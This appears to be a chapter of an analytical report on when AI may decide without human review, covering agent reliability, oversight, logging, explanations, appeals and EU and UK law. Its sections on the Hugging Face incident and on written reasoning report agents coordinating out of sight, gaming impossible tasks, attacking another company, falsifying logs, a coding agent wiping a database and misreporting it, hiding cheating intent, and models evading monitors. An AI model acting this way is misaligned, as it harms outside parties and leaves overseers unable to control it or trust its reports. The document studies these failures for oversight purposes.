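Running an agent more than once on each task can show whether its success varies from run to run or depends on the task, which a single run per task cannot show. Suppose an agent completes half of a group of two-hour tasks. If it has a 50% chance of completing each task, two runs of the same task will both succeed 25% of the time. If it always completes half of the tasks and never completes the others, both runs will succeed 50% of the time.

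METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. A company could delegate the first group with some confidence if it knew in advance which tasks belonged to it, but it could not tell this from their length alone.

Zhao analysed METR's repeated runs and found evidence against a constant or falling average risk of failure for five leading models in the older data. The result depends on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data. In the newer data, it also depends on how METR obtained the human times. It is therefore unclear whether an agent becomes more likely to fail the longer it works on a task.

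METR's tasks are also cleaner than most real work because they have clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on the companies' own work.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit security flaws. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher found during a six-day investigation at OpenAI.

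OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake, so they worked together on ways to get a passing score anyway. This led to the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. They were also trying to get around a check that, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never put in place.

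The agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, though such reasoning does not always reliably show why a model acts as it does. A test that only counted solved tasks would not have measured this behavior.

The incident is hard to turn into an error rate. At most a few percent of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched joined the attack, but 58% of the 1,200 that had made contact with one another did. The cases were also not independent, because agents assigned work to each other. One agent sent about 10% of all the assignments while it was active. The rule of three assumes independent cases, so it cannot be used to calculate the risk from such a group.

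The agents began exchanging messages on the evening of 8 July and started the attack on 11 July, so an alert about the messages could have come more than two days before it. The attack wound down on 12 July, after many of the runs ended for reasons METR could not establish. OpenAI's own investigation was outside METR's scope.

The investigators had about 1,300 records of individual runs as well as the messages. They found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of these records. The three investigators could not read all the material, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, but METR says it removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. METR also says it took care not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but that it stands by its findings.

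METR did not examine OpenAI's repairs. Ending a run stops an agent from doing more, but does not undo changes on another company's systems or recover information taken from them. Even without outside damage, restoring an agent to an earlier point may not help. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

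Since the attack, METR has called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents, The Decoder reports. Investigators would try to determine whether particular training had encouraged the behavior and whether the developer's planned changes would remove the cause. An investigation could take weeks or months.

The attack happened during a test of hacking skills, so it is weak evidence about how often an agent that handles refunds would attack anyone. But agents have also caused damage outside tests. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite a 2025 eWeek report that a coding agent from Replit wiped a production database and then gave a false account of what it had done. Such reports show that serious failures can happen in ordinary work, but not how common they are.

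### The case against fully autonomous agents

More than a year before the attack, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argued against giving agents this much freedom. Its four authors, who all worked at Hugging Face, divide systems into five levels by how much the AI model controls. The refund examples in the table are invented.

| Level | What the model controls | Refund example |
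|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing beyond its own output | Summarizes the complaint for a clerk |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | Pays or refuses |
| Tool call | How the program carries out a function | Fills in the amount and the account to pay |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to use, when and for how long | Pays, writes to the supplier and follows up |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, because it can write and run new code | Writes a program to resolve all complaints |

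Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research and existing products, then considered how a higher level of autonomy would affect values such as accuracy, consistency, privacy and safety. Language models sometimes produce false information at every level. At the lower levels this might lead to one wrong choice, but a multi-step agent can take further actions based on the mistake. A fully autonomous agent can also write code that overrides human control.

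They also argue that one harm can lead to others. An attacker who hijacks an agent and obtains confidential information can use that information to damage the user's reputation or finances and to find more victims. They accept that greater autonomy has benefits, such as more help with less guidance, but consider the safety risks too serious. They recommend semi-autonomous systems that keep some human control.

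This is an argument about possible harms, not a measurement of how often they happen at each level. It is most convincing for agents that can create new abilities for themselves, because nobody can test those abilities in advance. It is much weaker for a refund system that can only pay or refuse. That system stays at the second level even without human review, because removing the reviewer gives it no new powers.

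Adewumi and colleagues are more concerned about agents' goals. They first warn that an AI system could replace the goal people gave it with one that threatens humanity, and cite experiments in which leading models changed their goals. They also argue that models learn human faults such as prejudice and deception from their training data. In one experiment they cite, models appeared helpful while pursuing different goals, so dangerous behavior might emerge only after deployment. They reject setting a date for lifting their objection, because some of their arguments would apply however much the technology improved.

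Hidden behavior matters most for the claim that AI should sometimes decide alone. If a system behaves differently when people test it, a good record during testing is weak evidence of what it will do afterwards. Granting autonomy in stages would not solve this if the system behaved well until the last reviewer left. Keeping a reviewer would not solve it either unless the reviewer had some way to see the behavior.

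### Why approving every action can fail

A company could make its agent ask permission before every action. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, two of whom also wrote the 2025 paper, argue that this common form of oversight often fails. Users receive so many requests that they stop paying close attention, which the three researchers call approval fatigue. To judge a request, users also have to follow the agent's plan, its earlier actions and a lot of text that appears faster than they can read.

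People respond by taking shortcuts. Experienced software developers, for example, tend to assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. They also get less practice at the work itself, so they become worse at spotting mistakes. If the agent's developer then trains it on users' approvals, the training may reward confident summaries that tired people accept easily.

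As in the simple model of human review, a tired reviewer who misses most harmful requests but still refuses some harmless ones can do more harm than good. A company can limit fatigue by asking people to review only the actions that are hard to reverse.

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. 500 of the requests are for actions that are hard to reverse, and 80 of those are harmful. An alert reviewer blocks half of the harmful requests they read and wrongly refuses 2% of the others. If the reviewer read all 10,000 requests, they would block 50 harmful ones and wrongly refuse 198 others. If they read only the 500, they would block 40 and wrongly refuse about 8, with a twentieth of the work. To select those 500, the company must know which actions are hard to reverse, which is easier when the agent has a fixed list of tools than when it can write its own.

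Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also want people to stay in the process and concentrate on consequential actions. They recommend grouping related actions into a single review, giving reviewers regular breaks and planting known errors to check whether people still notice them. Reviewers should not benefit when the agent's work is approved.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks the person to authorize a series of actions as it carries them out. This difference is real, but their evidence about agents is limited. It includes users' own accounts and studies of other tasks, such as essay writing, but not how many harmful requests users approve.

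### What carries over from narrow systems

Whether a person reviews refunds or an agent's actions, the review helps only if it prevents more harm than it causes. In both cases, faults do more harm the longer they go undetected, but an agent can do new kinds of damage in that time instead of repeating the same mistake. Shared faults may be a greater danger with agents, because copies of the same model can also influence one another, as they did in the Hugging Face attack.

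The limits of an operating domain also apply to AI agents, whose success can vary widely between kinds of task. In a January note, METR (2026) reported that models' time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer tasks than on its set of mostly software and research tasks. A company that uses staged autonomy would therefore need to start a new record whenever it gives an agent another tool.

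The medical experiments are a less certain guide to how well people oversee agents. Doctors who saw an AI's diagnosis had one answer to judge and the facts of the case in front of them, whereas an agent's user may have to judge a step whose effect depends on what the agent does next. Automation bias probably affects both groups, but a company cannot use the rates at which doctors corrected the AI's errors to estimate how often its staff would stop a harmful action.

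Automatic limits may carry over best to AI agents, because nobody has to predict the specific error. A trading limit could have stopped Knight's orders even if nobody had found the old code that caused them. A £50 limit on refunds likewise caps the loss from each payment, whatever the agent's reason for making it, though the company also needs a daily total to stop an agent from making thousands of payments. Limits also need testing against agents that look for ways around them. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents made contact with each other even though OpenAI had intended to keep them apart.

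## Whether logs, explanations and reversal work

A £50 limit on refunds caps the loss from each payment, but somebody still has to find and correct wrong payments within the limit. The claim that AI should sometimes decide alone depends on people being able to do this with logs, explanations and reversal. Surveys and appeal records suggest that organizations often have these safeguards but can't use them, and that the people the safeguards should protect often don't use them either.

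### What a usable log contains

Suppose the refund system refuses an honest customer because it read her photograph as a blank image. An investigator needs at least five things from the log to find and correct this error.

| Field | Refund example | What an investigator can't establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The complaint, the order history and the photograph as the system received it | Whether the photograph arrived blank |
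| System version | The model, its instructions and the threshold for paying | Which other decisions have the same fault |
| Output | A 12% probability that the complaint is genuine | Whether the estimate or the threshold was wrong |
| Action | A refusal, sent by e-mail | What actually happened to the customer |
| Time | 14:02 on 3 March | When the fault began |

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) recommend that developers keep additional records for AI agents: the web pages and other outside information an agent read, its written reasoning, and the inputs and outputs of the software around the model. They also recommend a list of changes for each new version, so that investigators can check whether an update caused an incident.

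The model's version is hard to record because many companies rent a model from a provider, and the model behind a given name can change. The testing tool in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) records both the name the researcher requested and the name the provider reports, but the model may have changed even if the two names match. Inputs can also be hard to recover. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) points out that in a test, the material an agent saw may be spread across the test, the software around the model and the model's provider.

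A log can include an action without enough detail to reconstruct it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that queries a database. The log records the call but not the query or the data returned, so an auditor would know that the agent had looked something up, but not whose records it had read. In another example, the log records that an agent sent an e-mail, but not that a policy check blocked an earlier version, after which the agent changed the text and a person approved it. Without those steps, the auditor can't tell a routine e-mail from an attempt to get around the block.

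Nian and colleagues also prove that if a rule depends on information the log never records, nobody can determine from the log whether the system followed the rule. Suppose a shop requires a manager's approval for refunds above £500. Even a log of a million refunds can't be used to check this if it has no field for approvals, and adding the field later doesn't help with past refunds.

Auditors also need a record they can trust, but agents may falsify it, as some of OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face incident. One protection is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a short code calculated from the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. A digital signature lets outsiders verify the record without relying on the company's system. Only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed had any such protection. Delay doesn't seem to be why so few had it, because a tool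 that checked each action and wrote a signed, chained record added a median of only 8.3 milliseconds. But these methods only protect an entry after the system has written it, so they can't show that the entry was false or incomplete from the start.

### Who reads the log

A log reduces the harm from a fault only if someone uses it to detect the fault sooner or to find the decisions that need reversing. Suppose a software update makes the refund system refuse 100 honest customers a day. If an employee checks the log once a quarter, the system could refuse about 9,000 of them before anyone notices. If a program uses the same log to compare each day's refusals with the usual number, and alerts an employee who can stop the system, the total might be 100 or 200.

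Nian and colleagues measure the time from a violation to its discovery, but they treat it as a sign of quality rather than a condition for being auditable. By their definition, a system can be auditable even if the audit takes a year. That may be reasonable for assigning responsibility, but it is too lenient for a company that wants logs to replace a human reviewer.

Reading the logs is a large job. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) note in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* that AI systems produce large volumes of logs and that researchers still have no standard way to analyse them. In July, OpenAI's staff did not notice their agents' hacking for days, according to a Reuters report cited by Singapore Law Watch.

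Logs also have to be kept for longer than it takes to discover a fault. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. If a fault was discovered after five months, the provider would usually no longer have a record, and the investigation would depend on whether the customer had kept one. But keeping all logs forever would put privacy at risk, because they contain private messages and other sensitive information. Ezell and colleagues suggest a standard initial storage period, with longer storage for riskier uses such as financial decisions.

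Investigators without logs can sometimes still tell which agent wrote a text. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides statistical signals in the text each agent writes. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, the method attributed text to the right agent 21% to 24% of the time, compared with 0% to 4% for other methods. The method can't show whether an action broke a rule.

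### Whether organizations can reconstruct what happened

Many professionals doubt that their employers could explain a serious AI failure. *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* reports a 2026 survey by ISACA, a professional association, of more than 3,400 people in fields such as computer auditing and security. In the survey, 43% were completely or fairly confident that their organization could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to its leaders or regulators, while 27% had little or no confidence, according to an ISACA press release. Fifty-six percent did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, though some may have colleagues who do.

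AI agents also make it harder to tell who acted. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 28% of respondents could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person or system everywhere in their organization, and another 46% could do so only in some places. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports that 43% of organizations use shared or generic accounts for agents, and 31% let agents act under a person's identity. If five agents and a clerk share an account, the account name in the log doesn't show which of them issued a refund.

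Commercial products vary just as much. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined the public documentation of 30 agents. Ten gave users a detailed record of the agent's actions and reasoning, while 12 either offered no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a limit. Some companies may keep internal logs they don't describe publicly.

All of this evidence consists of opinions or documentation. A better test would be a drill in which an auditor picks an old decision at random and staff have a day to reconstruct it. None of these surveys reports results from one.

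### Understandable reasons and true reasons

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it gives the real reasons for a decision. Suppose the shop tells a customer that it refused her complaint because her photograph does not show the damage. This explanation is easy to understand, but it may not be faithful. The system may have learned that false complaints often contain spelling mistakes, and refused hers because it contained several. If so, she could take a better photograph and be refused again.

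The shop could check the reason given in the letter by running the same version of the system again, once with a clear photograph and once with the spelling corrected. If only the corrected spelling changes the result, that reason was wrong. To do this, the shop needs a log of the original input and the system's version. The test can also miss combined causes. For example, if the system refuses any complaint that has either a poor photograph or bad spelling, fixing only one of them won't change the result.

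The experiments on people and AI give little reason to expect that explanations help people spot errors. On average, explanations made no significant difference. Dermatologists often gave up a right answer when they thought a source supported the AI's wrong one. The sources may not have caused this, because they were not assigned at random, and the wrong answers that appeared to have support may have been more convincing even without the sources.

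Explanations can even improve results while making people worse at finding errors. Suppose an AI gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions right, and a reviewer can accept or reverse each one. These figures are invented:

| | Right decisions accepted | Wrong decisions accepted | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 80% | 50% | 230 |
| With explanations | 90% | 70% | 160 |
| No reviewer | 100% | 100% | 100 |

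The explanations cut the number of errors from 230 to 160, although the reviewer now misses 70 of the AI's errors instead of 50. The total falls only because the reviewer agrees more often with an AI that is usually right, and removing the reviewer would reduce errors further. If researchers report only accuracy or agreement, the explanations could therefore look like a success. Researchers need to report separately how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones.

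### When a model writes down its reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text looks like an ideal explanation because the model produces it while working on the task, and it is sometimes very useful. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and others in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning revealed a plan to cheat by skipping the tests of its code.

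But a model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced its answer. Researchers can check for this by adding a hint that changes the answer, then seeing whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Research by Anthropic found that a chain of thought does not always reflect the model's actual reasoning. The study by Baker and others also found that penalizing a model for thinking about cheating can teach it to hide the intention and cheat anyway. A developer who trains a model to write more acceptable reasoning may lose a warning sign without removing the behavior.

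This makes written reasoning more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. If an agent writes out a plan to attack another company, that is a good reason to stop it, even if the text doesn't fully explain how the model works. Finding no such plan is much weaker evidence that the agent is safe.

In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that this kind of monitoring had become harder. Its documentation for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, models of this class could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions. The evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them, so it shows that the model can do this but not how often it would. OpenAI found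 no evidence that Astra hid reasoning inside ordinary text.

OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate safety and security restrictions. A company using Astra may therefore face fewer violations but miss a larger share of them. Suppose an older model commits 100 violations and a monitor catches 80, while a newer one commits 50 and the monitor catches 20. The newer model commits half as many violations, but 30 go unnoticed instead of 20. OpenAI hasn't given the figures needed to tell whether this has happened with Astra.

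Future designs could make the problem worse. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes experts' concerns about looped Transformers, a design in which a model can repeat part of its internal calculation before writing the next word. More of the work can then happen without leaving any text to read. The experts feared that other companies would extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning, though they were not necessarily worried about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

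### Systems simple enough to inspect

Some decisions don't need a separate explanation because people can read the whole rule. The rule's calculation is the actual reason for the decision, so it can't misstate that reason. Suppose a bail score adds three points for a missed court date and two for a recent conviction, and detention is recommended at five. A lawyer who proves that the conviction belongs to someone else can see that the score should fall to three, below the level for detention.

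Using a simple points system instead of a more complex algorithm may sacrifice little accuracy. In the city studied by Angelova and colleagues, the points system achieved about six-sevenths of the algorithm's improvement over the judges. This result comes from one city and one kind of decision. A few facts about a person's past provide most of the useful information for that decision, but nobody could write a comparable list of points for reading an X-ray.

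A simple rule can still be a bad one. Robodebt's averaging was simple arithmetic, but people often could not find out how the department had calculated their debts. A rule has to be public as well as simple, and someone has to be able to stop its use.

Developers can write readable rules for what an AI agent may do, even though they can't read the model itself. The tool that added 8.3 milliseconds compares each action with such rules, then allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person. In tests, it blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. The testers chose the attacks, so the result is weak evidence of how the tool would perform against an opponent who knows the rules and looks for gaps. Even if the 48 had been a random sample, up to about 6% of attacks could still get through, by the rule of three.

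### Decisions that can and can't be undone

Wrong decisions fall into three classes according to how much people can undo.

| Class | Example | Value of finding the error sooner |
|---|---|---|
| People can undo it at once | A system wrongly puts a payment on hold, and a clerk releases it | Small, because little harm has occurred |
| Harm grows until someone corrects it | An insurer refuses to pay for a patient's rehabilitation | Large, because each day of delay adds harm |
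| Final | An agent e-mails a patient's medical records to a stranger | None for this patient, though it can protect others |

Singapore's IMDA, a government agency that has published a framework for AI agents, counts reversibility among the factors that determine an agent's risk, along with the range of actions the agent can take and its level of autonomy.

A reversible mistake can become irreversible with time. If an agent wrongly deletes a file, people can restore it from a backup, but not after 30 days if that is when the company erases its backups. Wrongly stopping someone's benefits may do little harm if they have savings, but without savings they may lose their home before the error is fixed. Before calling a decision reversible, an organization therefore has to compare how long it needs to find an error with how long the affected person can wait.

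Software can make some reversals easier. Google Cloud has proposed grouping an agent's actions so that people can reverse them together. This would help if an agent had changed 40 entries in a customer database, because undoing only some of the changes could leave the records inconsistent. But if the agent had also e-mailed a customer and she had read the message, she would still know what it said after the reversal.

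### Few people use the right to appeal

Reversing a decision often depends on the affected person noticing the mistake and complaining. Some of the best data on how often people complain comes from American health insurance. Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older people. They often require prior authorization, meaning the insurer must agree to pay before the patient receives care.

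*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organization KFF, reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed only 11.5% of these denials, but insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those appealed.

Some types of care have much higher denial rates. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) summarizes federal inspectors' findings on care after a hospital stay. The last column of the table is the product of the two columns before it.

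| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Denials reversed on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

These figures aren't error rates for AI. Insurers use AI to review some requests, but people made many of the denials, and KFF doesn't report how many were automated. A successful appeal also doesn't always mean that the first decision was unreasonable. The doctor may have left a document out of the original request, or the insurer may have reversed the denial to avoid an independent review that could lower the plan's official quality rating.

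The 80.7% rate may not apply to the other denials, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. But in 2024, appeals overturned about 380,000 denials, while 3.6 million went unchallenged. Even if only one in ten of the unchallenged denials was wrong, insurers left almost as many errors uncorrected as they reversed.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that in 2025 the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests and overturned 67% of the denials that people appealed. The figures don't include the appeal rate. They also cover fewer insurers than the earlier ones and exclude urgent requests, so they don't show that denials rose or that appeals became less successful.

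Winning an appeal doesn't undo all the harm. The federal inspectors found that an initial denial delayed care after a hospital stay by five to six days on average, and many patients had to pay part of the cost of each extra day in the hospital. A patient who wins may also have to appeal again. The Center for Medicare Advocacy (2026) cites the head of a nursing-home association who said he had helped residents of his chain appeal up to 12 times to continue their stays, winning every time. This is an anecdote from someone with a financial interest in longer stays, but if it is accurate, each appeal corrected one decision without changing the process that produced it, much as Robodebt continued after tribunals rejected its method.

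An organization that lets AI decide alone therefore can't treat a low number of complaints as evidence of accuracy. It could instead have people decide a random sample of cases again, whether or not anyone appealed, without seeing the AI's answer. The estimated error rate then wouldn't depend on who has the time, health or confidence to complain. Some reviews can also start automatically. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial on appeal, the case goes to an independent reviewer without a second request from the patient, though this helps only patients who made the first appeal.

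### Matching human checkpoints to risk and reversibility

If people can't approve or undo every action, they have to choose where to step in. The 2026 Singapore Consensus recommends placing human decisions at defined points based on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. It acknowledges that nobody can approve each step of a long task, and lists several kinds of oversight, including advance approval, live monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted review. An agent with a reliable record can earn looser requirements, which is a form of staged autonomy.

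For the shop's refund agent, the principle might lead to these rules:

| Action | If it is wrong | Human checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Refund of £15 | The shop loses a small amount | An employee reviews a sample each week |
| Suspending a customer's account | Harm grows while the customer can't use it | The customer gets a day's notice, and an employee can cancel |
| Permanently deleting a customer's records | The shop can't recover them | An employee approves it first |

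Someone other than the agent has to put each action in the right row. If the agent classifies its own actions, one misunderstanding can both cause a wrong action and remove the checkpoint that would have stopped it.

The Singapore Consensus bases this principle on company practices, regulations and research, but reports no trial in which the approach reduced harm. Microsoft argues for sending only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a person, and Perplexity and Anthropic warn that asking for approval too often leads to approval fatigue.

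Waiting for approval can also have irreversible consequences. The Air Force's ground-collision system makes a highly consequential decision when it takes control of an aircraft, but a pilot who has fainted cannot approve it. In such cases, human approval has to come earlier, when people test the system and decide exactly when it may take control.

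## Legal tests for removing the human

Lawmakers can require a person to review automated decisions, as EU law mainly does, or require proof that the system performs well enough to decide alone, as British law does for self-driving vehicles. Where the law allows neither approach, a government may have to suspend its own rules, as Utah did for prescription renewals.

| Law | What it requires | Position in late 2026 |
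|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | No important decision by software alone, with exceptions | In force since 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | People who can oversee high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Human review on request, with stricter rules for sensitive data | In force since February 2026 |
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Great Britain) | Driving at least as safe as a careful and competent person's | Safety principles still in draft |

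### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main data protection law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. This would cover a mortgage refusal but not a film recommendation. An organization may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if another law allows it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

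Article 22 protects people even if they don't object, although it is worded as a "right". In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the article is a prohibition in principle, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains.

The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. According to IAPP's *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, a lender denied credit to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied information about her. SCHUFA then refused to tell her how it had calculated her score, citing trade secrets. If the lender alone had counted as the decision-maker, perhaps nobody would have owed her an explanation, because the lender didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA could say it had made no decision.

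The CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if lenders "draw strongly" on it, as Matheson's *CJEU Delivers Important Decision on Automated Decision-making Under the GDPR* reports. Having a bank employee sign each refusal therefore doesn't take the score outside Article 22. An employee who refuses everyone below a fixed score clearly draws strongly on it, but it is less clear that one who departs from the score in one case out of five does.

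Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* describes a February 2025 ruling on explanations of automated decisions. A customer known as CK could not get a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that CK was entitled to the relevant information about the procedure and principles behind the result. Handing over a complex algorithm isn't enough, because the person must be able to understand the decision and challenge it. A company that claims this would reveal trade secrets must show the material to a court or regulator, which weighs the two interests. An easily understood but false reason would not meet this standard, though CK would have trouble detecting one.

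### Human oversight in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. For some systems, a human on the loop who supervises and has a stop button may be enough. But when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

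Under the article, overseers should also remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is a weak safeguard, since even the specially trained doctors in Pakistan made more errors when the AI's advice was wrong.

Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime, and high-risk systems will have to comply with both once the postponed duties start.

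### The UK's change of default

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

A lender that wants software to refuse loans without human review must first show, in the EU, that one of the exceptions applies. In the UK it can generally go ahead, but it must tell applicants about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human review if they ask. Stricter rules still apply to decisions that use sensitive information such as health data. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published draft guidance on 31 March 2026, which Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* calls relatively dense.

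Under the new rules, a human reviews the decision after it is made instead of before, and only for people who ask. That may be enough for someone refused a phone contract, but it protects people much less when they are ill or don't know that the decision was wrong. Few Medicare Advantage denials led to an appeal.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, as Article 22 does. Another 14 emphasize that officials must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

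Green found that none of the policies required anyone to test whether people could oversee the system before an agency adopted it. He argues that they usually can't, because they follow wrong advice and often override the algorithm when it is right. That claim is too sweeping, since some judges in the bail studies outperformed the algorithm, and Green himself cites a child-welfare program whose staff caught many of its algorithm's errors. But his criticism of the policies still holds, because people are often bad at oversight and nobody has to check whether they can do it.

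Some guidance tries to prevent rubber-stamping by treating a decision as solely automated if the reviewer agrees with the algorithm too often. This can increase errors. Suppose a lender's software gets 200 of 10,000 yes-or-no decisions wrong, and managers expect reviewers to override 5% of decisions, or 500, to show that their work is meaningful. Even if the reviewers correct all 200 errors, they must also reverse 300 correct decisions, so the number of errors rises from 200 to 300.

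Green's other concern is that a human reviewer makes a bad system look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, as long as it didn't determine the sentence. The court upheld one man's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can't improve sentences if it isn't allowed to change them. If the court doubted the score's accuracy, he argues, it should have barred its use until the score improved.

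### The moral crumple zone

A required reviewer also gives organizations someone to blame. Green describes how Detroit police arrested an innocent man because of a wrong match by a face-recognition system. The three companies behind the technology and the police chief all blamed the police work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and neither disciplined officer had chosen to buy it.

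The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over what went wrong. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her metaphor, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organization behind it.

A person who takes the blame is a crumple zone if they lacked the evidence, time or authority to do better. A rushed refund clerk who can't see the photograph is one, though the log will still record that the clerk approved the refusal. Detroit's officers were not, because they could have investigated more carefully. Nor was the Waymo assistant, who made a real mistake in saying that a school bus had no active signals.

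Once Britain's Automated Vehicles Act is fully in force, a person in the driving seat will generally be immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. The company behind the system will be responsible for keeping it up to standard.

### Green's alternative, tested on earlier cases

Green doesn't want governments to simply remove the reviewers. He proposes that an agency justify an algorithm in writing before using it, and that the public or an elected body then approve or reject it. The agency would have to show that the use doesn't cross a "red line", such as violating basic rights. It would then consider how much the decision depends on individual judgment and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

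| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

Before using people and the algorithm together, the agency must test the combination in experiments, ideally with members of the public and then with its own staff. It must also keep monitoring the results, because reviewers' habits can change after months of use.

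Diabetic eye screening passes easily. The question is narrow, the trial was rigorous, and the proposal would let the software decide.

Robodebt should have failed the approval stage, because the department had no evidence of accuracy to put in the report. But officials who had misled the cabinet could have misled the public in the report too. The stage works only if outsiders can check the agency's claims. It also needs a way to withdraw approval, since public criticism alone was slow to stop Robodebt.

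Bail is the hardest case. Green thinks it requires judges to balance several considerations, so people would remain in charge by default. That would have been a good result in Dane County, where the score offered no clear improvement, but in the mid-Atlantic city it would have left the decision to judges who made more of both kinds of error than the algorithm. The agency has to justify using the algorithm but never has to show that its current decision-makers are any good. Green does say that rejecting an algorithm needn't mean leaving things as they are, but a fairer test would require the same evidence about the current decision-makers as about the algorithm.

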